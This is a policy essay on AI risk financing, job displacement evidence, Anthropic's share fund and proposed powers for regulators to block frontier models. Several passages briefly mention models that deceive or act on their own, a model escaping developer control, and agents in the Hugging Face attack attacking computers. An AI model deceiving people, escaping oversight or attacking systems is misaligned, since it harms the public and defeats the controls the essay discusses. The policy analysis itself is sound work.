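### How to limit moral hazard

Any promise to cover somebody else's losses can create moral hazard. Suppose a developer is considering a project with equal chances of gaining $60 billion and losing $100 billion. The project loses $20 billion on average, so owners who had to bear the whole loss would reject it. If they expect the government to cover $80 billion of the loss, they stand to gain $60 billion or lose $20 billion, an average gain of $20 billion. They would therefore go ahead, and taxpayers would lose $40 billion on average.

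A government promise to cover losses can encourage an AI developer to take more risk. If the promise covers loans for a data centre, it also makes lenders careless, because they have less reason to check whether the developer can repay. A developer considering the early release of a dangerous model doesn't need a formal promise to have a similar incentive, because others already bear any harm beyond the value of its assets. It may also feel less responsible for the victims if it expects the government to help them.

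A promise of "no bailouts" would remove the problem if everyone believed it, but investors know that a government facing a collapsing economy or millions of victims will be under great pressure to break it. Trout argues that offering limited help on terms agreed in advance can be better, because companies may then accept more responsibility themselves. Private companies provided more insurance under both the nuclear and terrorism schemes than they would have without them.

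The terms of any public backing should make owners lose money before taxpayers do. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government protected all of its depositors, but its shareholders lost their investment. The 2008 bank rescue was gentler on owners. Schiff describes it as forgiving executives' gambling debts, which is somewhat unfair, since the Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion. But even though the Treasury made a profit, many shareholders and executives kept far more than they would have without help, so other firms could still conclude that big risks are safe to take.

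The government should also charge for its protection, and charge riskier companies more, but it has a poor record of doing so. The federal flood insurance programme has struggled to set adequate prices. The terrorism scheme does not vary its charges by risk, and Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than similar schemes in other countries did. Price also matters for a loan guarantee. In the earlier example, a developer that paid the full $3 billion a year would get no subsidy and would have little reason to ask for a guarantee unless private lenders were being too cautious.

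Whoever provides the cover needs the right to inspect the company and to withdraw the cover if the company ignores warnings. Evaluators embedded in the company could supply some of the information the provider needs. An insurer with the same access as those evaluators might have learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its hacking tests and raised the premium. Executives rushing to meet a release date might have taken a higher premium more seriously than an employee's email.

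The government could charge a company in advance for the catastrophic harm it couldn't pay for. In the example at the start, society expects to lose $100 billion a year and the company at most $10 billion, so the charge would be at least $90 billion a year. The company would then want to buy the $20 billion precaution, because halving the risk would also halve the charge. The money could pay for safety research or go into a fund for victims. The charge would work even for disasters that no insurance could compensate, since its main purpose is to change what the company does beforehand.

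Nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1%. If it is 0.1%, the right charge is $9 billion, and a $90 billion bill might ruin a fairly safe company. Even with weeks of inside access, METR couldn't measure precisely how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to measure. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests starting with an exercise that the federal government already runs for terrorism, in which insurers must estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. The first estimates for AI would be rough but cheap to produce, and insurers that had to risk their own money on them would have a reason to improve them.

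## What can companies do about economic disruption?

Insurance against AI accidents wouldn't help workers who lose their jobs to a system that works as intended. They can usually claim unemployment benefits, but only for a limited time. How much more help is needed depends on how many workers lose their jobs, and economists disagree about how much AI has reduced employment so far.

### What has happened to jobs so far

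The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could do or speed up.

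They then compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young people in the more exposed jobs at the start, there were about 89 at the end, but there would have been about 110 if employment had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs. This 19% shortfall was up from 15% in July 2025.

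Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in even the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they already had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

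Other studies have found much smaller effects. Chandar, one of the three Stanford economists, used the US government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, in a separate 2025 study. That study found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on either of more than a percent or two. Even Anthropic, whose chief executive has made the most alarming forecasts, described its own 2026 study of the labour market as groundwork laid "before meaningful effects have emerged."

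*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how young workers' employment changed in highly exposed jobs relative to other jobs, then subtracts the same measure for older workers. In the Current Population Survey, the result is −0.127, a relative loss of roughly 12%, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed.

### Why the studies disagree

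One reason is that the studies cover different people. Suppose young workers in exposed occupations make up 3% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.6%, which would be very hard to see in a study of all workers. The studies also cover different years. The Danish data ended in 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

The samples also differ. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations, and it excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. The Current Population Survey represents the country better but interviews far fewer people, so its estimates for narrow groups are noisy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that the difference between ADP and the national surveys is concentrated in education, health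 care and public administration. Part of the difference comes from recent changes to the Census Bureau's population weights.

The best reason not to read the 19% figure as 19% of young people losing their jobs is that it is a relative gap, which can widen without anyone being out of work. When a young person becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other.

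The hardest question is how much of the gap AI caused. Another possible cause is interest rates, which rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, when many technology firms were cutting back. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford economists argue that interest rates don't explain why hiring fell so much more at entry level. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. They present their results as descriptive facts and don't claim that AI caused all of them.

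AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but there is no sign yet of mass unemployment. An 11% fall over three and a half years is serious for new graduates, but it is much smaller than the halving of entry-level white-collar jobs that Amodei has predicted.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

AI could still have much larger effects later. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, presents a model of the US economy built by a team that included the economists Anton Korinek and Chad Jones. It describes three scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

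The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. AI may leave a task unchanged, help a person do it, take it over or create a new one. For example, AI might record a patient's vital signs for a nurse, but it can't bathe the patient. Users of the model choose how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how often it works without them, how much more productive it makes them, and how long displaced workers take to find a new job.

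| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What AI can do by 2030** | About as much for the economy as the internet did | Half of all knowledge work, mostly by itself | Nearly all knowledge work, better than people and by itself |
| **How businesses use it** | Gradually | Most knowledge work still happens without it | They adopt it quickly, and it creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people |
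| **US GDP in 2030** | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| **Gain over an economy without AI** | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| **Workers' share of GDP** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The extreme scenario probably requires recursive self-improvement. In that scenario, by 2030 the economy is growing by about 15% a year, unemployment is nearly 12%, and pay for knowledge workers is more than 10% lower than it would be without AI. Pay for other workers rises because demand for construction workers and nurses grows as the economy gets richer.

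Workers' total income, calculated by multiplying GDP by their share, is a little over $20 trillion in all three scenarios, about the same as it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, the economy produces an extra $10.9 trillion a year, and the owners of capital receive practically all of it. The country could easily afford to compensate everyone who lost out, but the money would initially go to shareholders.

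These results depend on what the model leaves out. It includes no highly capable robots, so a programmer who loses a job can still become an electrician. It also omits recessions, financial crises and government policy, and doesn't follow individual workers, so it can only roughly estimate what losing a job costs them. Anthropic sent a draft to outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, without asking them to endorse it. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic benefits when investors believe AI is powerful, but it published these objections alongside the model.

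Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 Americans in August. The typical respondent's expectations implied something close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of around 5%. About one in ten had views in line with the extreme scenario.

### What a developer can change

| What somebody could change | Who controls it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Developer | Customers can switch to a cheaper rival |
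| Release dates | Developer | Rivals can release their models anyway |
| Data on how people use AI | Developer | The data don't show who lost a job |
| Retraining grants | Developer or government | Developers' grants have been small |
| Gifts of shares | Developer | Their value depends on the share price |
| Taxes | Government | Companies and investors try to avoid them |
| Unemployment insurance | Government | It mostly helps people who already had a job |
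| Income support | Government | It needs large and lasting revenue |
| Labour law | Government | It can protect existing staff but can't make firms hire |

Raising prices is a weak way for an AI developer to limit job losses. Suppose a developer charges $20,000 a year for a system that can do the work of a clerk paid $60,000. It would have to more than triple its price to give the employer a financial reason to keep the clerk, and a rival charging $25,000 would win the customer long before then.

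Delaying a release has the same problem. Anthropic writes in its June 2026 *Economic Policy Framework* that "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market." It would support government rules on the pace of job displacement once unemployment reached about 10%, provided the rules applied to every company.

A developer can also influence how its customers use AI. Amodei says that Anthropic always tries to help customers find new ways to earn revenue with their existing staff, rather than focus on cutting costs. Anthropic's framework suggests that businesses retrain people and redesign junior jobs around AI. Redesigning junior jobs is the more useful suggestion, since most of the job losses so far have come from reduced hiring of young people. But customers decide whether to follow this advice, and they pay the developer even if they don't.

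Data may be the most valuable thing a developer can contribute cheaply. The Stanford economists used Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, to separate occupations where AI replaces human work from those where it assists workers. They could not have learned this from payroll records alone. If every large developer published comparable data, economists would have a much better chance of identifying which jobs are in danger. Anthropic supports requiring AI developers, including itself, to report such data.

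Developers' grants are tiny compared with the problem. Gizmodo reported in June that Anthropic had pledged $350 million to help find solutions. In October, Anthropic said it had committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. Even the larger figure is only about $2 for each of the roughly 170 million workers in the US. Anthropic is also paying for Claude Corps, which places fellows with non-profits. Fortune reports that at least 400 host organisations will each receive $10,000 and free use of Claude. The cash grants total at least $4 million, not including the fellows' pay.

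Companies find it easier to pay for harm that they can measure. Amodei says that AI companies should cover the increases in electricity prices that their data centres cause, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. A utility can estimate how much a data centre adds to its customers' bills, but nobody can calculate what Anthropic should pay for a job that a graduate never got.

### What only a government can do

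In the economic part of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that powerful AI could make growth very fast while also making inequality hard to reverse. Most arguments about redistribution assume that growth is fragile, and governments usually worry that higher taxes will slow it. If Amodei is right, they should worry less about encouraging growth and more about sharing it. He would accept some inefficiency to slow job losses, for example by giving tax breaks to employers who avoid layoffs, because productivity gains from AI would probably cover the cost.

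The argument works well if the expected growth occurs. In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI adds only 1.6% to GDP by 2030, which leaves far less money to cover mistakes. Amodei also thinks that people's need for purpose matters more than their need for income, and that policy can't meet that need directly but can provide more time to address it.

Brookings described Anthropic as the first leading developer to publish an economic policy framework. It bases its proposals mainly on the unemployment rate.

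- **About 5%:** Give Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. Add wage insurance, training grants and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles.
- **About 10%:** Extend unemployment benefits automatically, and make monthly payments to people who have exhausted them or can't find a first job.
- **Above historical peaks:** Replace lost income for much of the workforce, perhaps through a universal basic income. Possible sources of money include higher capital gains taxes, taxes on consumption and levies on AI use.

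The framework generally points out where its evidence is weak. For example, it reports that wage insurance seemed to pay for itself in the US but did less well in Canada and Germany. It also notes that investment accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At 5% a year, $1,000 would become only about $1,280 in five years.

But many of the early measures would miss the people AI seems to have hurt so far, young people trying to start a career. Wage insurance helps people who have lost a better-paid job, American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, and tax credits for keeping staff don't help applicants. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for people who can't find a first job, but only in its plan for 10% unemployment. Young people shut out of a career would need help even if the national rate were 4%.

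The unemployment rate is also a poor trigger for the most ambitious measures. Unemployment in Anthropic's extreme scenario is below the US rate of 14.8% in April 2020, so those measures might not start even though capital's share of the economy had risen by almost 15 percentage points. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but governments would do better to write these into the triggers.

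*Gizmodo* mocked the framework as "a Concept of a Plan." This is unfair to the detailed proposals for scenarios with lower unemployment, but Anthropic does say it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the worst case. An earlier list from Anthropic mentioned taxing automation if job losses were moderate, to offset the externality that rapid automation imposes on workers. It is reasonable to keep studying such ideas, but Anthropic's interests and the public's are most likely to conflict over who pays.

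### How much would Anthropic's shares pay for?

Anthropic's largest private remedy for economic disruption is a promise of shares. *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026) commits 5% of the company to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. If the board measured each increase from that baseline and added the full 2% each time, the fund would hold 9% of the company once its value reached twice the baseline.

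The extra shares are optional, and the reports differ on what would trigger them. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, mentions unspecified revenue targets, but Anthropic's announcement refers to the company's value.

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading, so a 5% stake was worth $87.5 billion. Divided among 170 million US workers, that stake would provide a one-time payment of about $515 each. The next day, the shares closed at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), down about 8%, which reduced the stake's value by about $7 billion.

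The fund could give each person more if it helped only the newly unemployed. If unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, about 8.5 million more people would be out of work, and the fund could give each of them about $10,000. But a fairly ordinary spell of unemployment benefits, $450 a week for 26 weeks, would cost $11,700 per person, or about $99 billion in total. Anthropic's gift would therefore run out before it covered one normal round of benefits.

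Selling all the fund's shares quickly would probably push the price down, because its stake is worth about as much as all the shares in Anthropic's public offering, the largest on record. If the fund instead gave away 5% of its first-day value each year, it would distribute about $4.4 billion annually, or $26 per worker.

The fund would be very small as a replacement for unemployment insurance, but it is generous as charity. Its stake is about as large as the Gates Foundation's endowment, and $4.4 billion a year could pay for a lot of retraining or research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the fund and earlier pledges would commit about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit. At the first-day price, those shares would be worth $350 billion, or about $2,060 per worker.

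Giving shares also lets a company keep the cash it needs for other spending, though it reduces the portion of the company that other investors own. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026.

The weakest part of the plan is Anthropic's control over the fund. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares will stay under Anthropic's control until the fund gives them away or spends the proceeds. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) also describes it as an entity within the company. Anthropic says this form lets it choose between different kinds of giving, including direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic also rules out using the shares for lobbying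 or political donations. However, a company like this one has no duty to pay out a minimum amount each year, while US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets annually.

Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Anthropic's board will decide whether to add shares to the fund. According to Zinner, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and its trustees choose their own successors. The founders control the vote for the other three directors. Workers who lose their jobs to AI therefore have no say in the fund and no legal right to its money.

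The fund's value also depends on one company. If Anthropic prospers by automating work, the fund will grow when workers need it most. But if a rival automates the work and Anthropic fails, displaced workers will get nothing from the fund.

### Who would own the gains?

Other proposals would give the public a share that doesn't depend on a company's generosity. They differ in who owns the assets and who loses when the assets fall in value.

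| Proposal | Who owns the assets | Who bears losses | Risk of biased regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's own fund** | Anthropic | The fund's possible recipients | Low |
| **Public wealth fund** | The public, through a fund | Citizens, through smaller payments | Low if it owns many companies |
| **Government stake in a developer** | The government | Taxpayers, if the government paid for the shares | High if it owns only one developer |
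| **Tax on AI profits** | Private shareholders | Shareholders first, then the budget | Moderate, and similar for all developers |

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, which would invest on behalf of citizens and pass on the returns. Alaska already has a similar fund, financed by oil money, that pays residents a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000. A national fund would have to be very large to pay similar amounts. Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $265 billion, which would require a fund of about $6.6 trillion if it paid out 4% of its value annually. If AI developers were together worth $10 trillion and each contributed 5% of its shares, the fund would start with $500 billion and, at the same payout rate, could pay each adult about $75 a year.

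A wealth fund that relied on gifts from developers would be mostly symbolic for many years. A government could put in more by taxing or borrowing, but borrowing to buy shares would leave taxpayers with the debt if the market crashed. A fund that bought shares across the whole economy would be safer than one that held only AI companies. It would also benefit from AI no matter which developer won, because many profits may go to the businesses that use AI.

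Norway's oil fund, one of the largest investors in the world, effectively limits conflicts of interest by buying assets only outside Norway, so the government doesn't regulate most of the companies it partly owns. The US can't easily copy this, since many of the companies it would want to invest in are American. But it could still spread its investments widely and let independent managers run its fund.

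A government stake in a single developer creates a worse conflict of interest. OpenAI reportedly considered giving the US government a 5% stake. If that stake were worth $88 billion, and blocking a dangerous model lowered the developer's value by 10%, the government would lose almost $9 billion on paper. Even if officials never decided to put money before safety, they might approve the model because they would be weighing uncertain risks against a certain loss.

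The federal government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, however, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. That is a larger claim on profits than a 5% shareholding would give it. A shareholding in only one company is dangerous because it gives the government much more reason than the tax does to favour that company over its competitors. If the government owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would gain whenever customers moved from Claude to ChatGPT, and Anthropic could reasonably doubt that its regulator was neutral.

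Owning the same percentage of every large developer would reduce this favouritism, though the government would still gain from lenient regulation of the whole industry. It could also hold non-voting shares like those Amazon and Google own in Anthropic, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have rights under their contracts that their shares don't give them. Similarly, a government without votes could still put pressure on a developer through regulation and contracts.

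How much taxpayers could lose depends on how the government gets its shares. If OpenAI donated them, its other owners would bear the cost and taxpayers could lose only what they had been given, whereas taxpayers could lose the whole purchase price if the government bought them. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised, so it risked public money but would share in any recovery. Any shareholding would make it harder for a government to let a failing developer go bankrupt, which would add to the bailout problem.

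On the right, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that government shareholdings would concentrate more power in Washington instead of leaving economic decisions to the market. On the left, the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) is more concerned about the power AI companies already have. It treats public shareholdings, such as those Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, as one possible way to make Anthropic accountable and share its profits. Both concerns are justified. A non-voting stake would answer much of Kyrylenko's objection but do little to make a company accountable.

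### Taxing the gains

Taxes avoid many of the problems of ownership, because a government can take part of the gains without choosing which companies to own. The existing tax system would collect more in Anthropic's extreme scenario than it would without AI. If US governments take 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income, they would raise about $7.0 trillion in 2030 without AI, or 21% of GDP. In the extreme scenario, they would raise about $8.7 trillion, although this would be a smaller share of GDP, at 19.5%.

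The extra $1.6 trillion a year would be about eighteen times the value of Anthropic's one-time gift. If unemployment were seven percentage points higher than usual, about 12 million more people would be out of work. Paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost about $360 billion. So if AI made the economy as rich as this scenario assumes, the US could afford generous support without raising tax rates, although it might choose to use some of the money to reduce its deficit. It would be dangerous if AI replaced many workers but added little to growth, because governments would then have more people to support and little new revenue.

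Governments may still want to tax capital more heavily because, according to Anthropic's framework, workers' income faces much higher effective rates. Amodei favours a higher capital gains tax, which would reach the fortunes of founders and early investors, but usually only when they sold their shares. Under US law, an owner who holds shares until death can pass them on without anyone ever paying income tax on the gain. A tax on company profits is harder to defer, but it raises little from a developer that spends everything it earns on computers.

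Governments could also tax AI use directly, for example by charging for each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Such a tax would raise money even from unprofitable developers, and it would slow automation by making AI more expensive. But it would also fall on people who use AI to help with their work, such as a nurse drafting discharge instructions. The Stanford results suggest that taxing this kind of use would be a serious mistake, because employment has held up or grown where it is common. To tax only the AI that replaces people, a government would need to know how each customer was using it, and for now the developers have most of that information.

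## What powers do developers want governments to take?

To tax or regulate AI, a government would need information that only developers have. Several developers now say they would share it, but they disagree about what the government should be able to do with it. Anthropic has described a law in some detail, and its requests have become more demanding since the summer. OpenAI wants limits on superintelligence but hasn't explained how anyone would enforce them. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have mostly endorsed plans that others wrote.

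### Amodei's September plan

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for its rivals. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side could verify the other's actions. The steps don't have to happen in that order, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

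He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers of powerful AI by studying them for longer. He now considers a slowdown worthwhile because researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave.

By admitting evaluators, Anthropic gives up some secrecy and risks embarrassing findings. Limits on progress would slow it down, but a limit has to be defined with a number, and "unchecked" is too vague for that. China would have to concede the most in the global step, slowing down while the US went on blocking its access to advanced chips. Chinese leaders have little reason to accept that bargain unless they fear losing control of AI about as much as Amodei does. The White House has at least taken steps towards a hotline with China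 for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. He argued that supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. That is weak evidence about the merits of the plan, but Karpf is right about penalties.

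### The five principles of November

Amodei partly answers this objection in his essay of 30 November, where he asks for a law. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five things Amodei wants the law to contain. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, says they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

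| Principle | What developers would have to do | What Anthropic would give up | What a law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Assess each new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Fairly little, since it already publishes Risk Reports | Which incidents are serious |
| **Testing and audits** | Submit models to a government agency or to testers it licenses | The final say over what it trains and releases | How much risk is unacceptable |
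| **Embedded evaluators** | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have | Some secrecy, which it has already offered | Who chooses the evaluators and pays them |
| **Speed limit** | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Some of the speed of its research | How much more capable a model must be |
| **Pacing** | Hold back models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their capabilities | Possibly its best products, for as long as the problem lasts | Where the thresholds are |

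The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks on a developer to see whether attackers could steal its model weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

The biggest change since June is that Amodei now also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use of models. In June, he wanted mandatory tests for models above a certain amount of computing power and a government that could block unsafe releases, according to the summary in *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The Hugging Face attack is a strong argument for the broader power, since most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a regulator that examined only products would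 have had no reason to look at it.

### What a power to block would involve

A regulator has to know a model exists before it can block it. A limit based on computing power helps because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The developer would then file its risk assessment, testers would examine the model during development, and the regulator would compare their results with a legal standard. If the model failed, the regulator would order the company to stop, and the company could appeal.

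An order against a release would be fairly easy to enforce, because customers would notice a new model. An order against training or internal use is harder to enforce, because the work happens on the company's own computers. Embedded evaluators would be most useful for this second kind of order, because they could see whether the company had obeyed.

Such an order could be very expensive. Anthropic pays SpaceX alone $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If an order left that computing power idle for two months, it would waste $2.5 billion. Anthropic could use much of it to serve customers instead, but it would still lose time on its next model.

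The hardest part is setting the standard for when a government may block a model. Amodei would allow it when a model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", but nobody can measure that risk as precisely as an engineer can measure the strength of an aircraft wing. Suppose that two out of every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also fails 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would block about 12 models, and about ten of those would be safe. That might be justified if a dangerous model could kill a million people. But developers would fight many of the orders, often with good reason, and officials who kept losing might become too timid to use the power at all.

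A president could also abuse a power this broad to punish a company that had criticised him or help one that had supported him. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." This would protect developers, and it would also protect the public from a regulator who approves a friend's dangerous model. The process would have to be quick, because a model that is already attacking other computers could continue to do so during a hearing.

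### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, six weeks before the November essay, Politico reported on a confidential draft bill it had obtained, which Anthropic's staff had shown to lawmakers. The bill was much weaker than what the essay proposed. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was real and said it represented the framework it had advocated since June.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it about any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their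 assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were furious about the draft, some of them "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He also argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model.

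The word "imminent" greatly weakens the power, because a regulator might have to wait until an attack was under way. For example, a model might have a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in harm within the next two years. The expected loss would be $5 billion, five times the threshold, but a court could easily decide that the danger was neither foreseeable enough nor close enough.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. He wanted the court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as courts already can when a workplace is dangerous, but also to guard against abuse of the power. He conceded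 that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power when needed.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are a poor comparison because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that the only people watching a developer for the government would probably be evaluators the developer had picked. His case for acting first is strong as long as a company can get a hearing soon afterwards, because a wrongly blocked model costs its developer some revenue, while a dangerous one could do damage that no court can reverse.

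Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the draft's thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Borrowing them was less cautious than it sounds, because California uses them mainly to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on, whereas the draft used them to limit when the government could step in.

### Overriding the states

The bill's most contentious feature was preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Suppose a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an accident and a state wanted a report within 24 hours. If the federal law is a floor, developers in that state have to report within 24 hours. If it is a ceiling, the state can't set a deadline shorter than 72 hours. A ceiling spares companies from following up to 50 sets of rules, but if the federal law is weak, a ceiling can leave the public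 worse off than no federal law would.

Mowshowitz's main complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) is how much state law the draft would have overridden. He found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but for this reason not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, said the draft's wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models.

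The draft was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's framework. In June, the company wrote that Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework, and that any preemption should be "surgical". Cimino said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and kept state rules that let people sue for harm. He noted that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. He also promised changes clarifying that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

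Amodei himself replied to Calvin, agreeing that Anthropic could have handled the draft better and taking responsibility for it. But he thought the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the past year far outweighed the mistakes on Calvin's list. His examples included supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and building strong safeguards against biological weapons. He also said that strong resistance to corporate power is healthy in a free society.

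This is a fair defence of Anthropic's record but not of the draft, since a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still offer lawmakers a bad bill. Cimino's best point is that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, so it may show what Anthropic would accept in a compromise rather than what it would choose. Mowshowitz answers that the first draft becomes the starting point for bargaining, so Anthropic should have asked for more.

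By the end of November, Amodei wanted to leave more power to the states than the June framework did. That framework would have let a strong enough federal law override the states on the safety matters it covered. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". Anthropic would give up the convenience of a single national rulebook. But "most" allows exceptions, and the draft showed that a lot can depend on them.

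### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is Amodei's most specific proposal. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. Parekh reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a version under which researchers can also use the new model immediately for safety and security work.

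Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has committed to only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on Anthropic to satisfy investors and keep up with its rivals. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

The wait delays research by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the older model. If a new model would let them work 25% faster, a 60-day wait would set them back 12 days, because the work they did in that time would have taken 48 days with the new model. If the new model would double their speed, the wait would set them back 30 days. The rule therefore has little effect when models improve in small steps and much more when they improve in leaps, which is what Amodei fears. If AI could someday design its own successor in a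 week, the rule would still keep each new model out of the process for at least two months. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the reaction from accelerating out of control.

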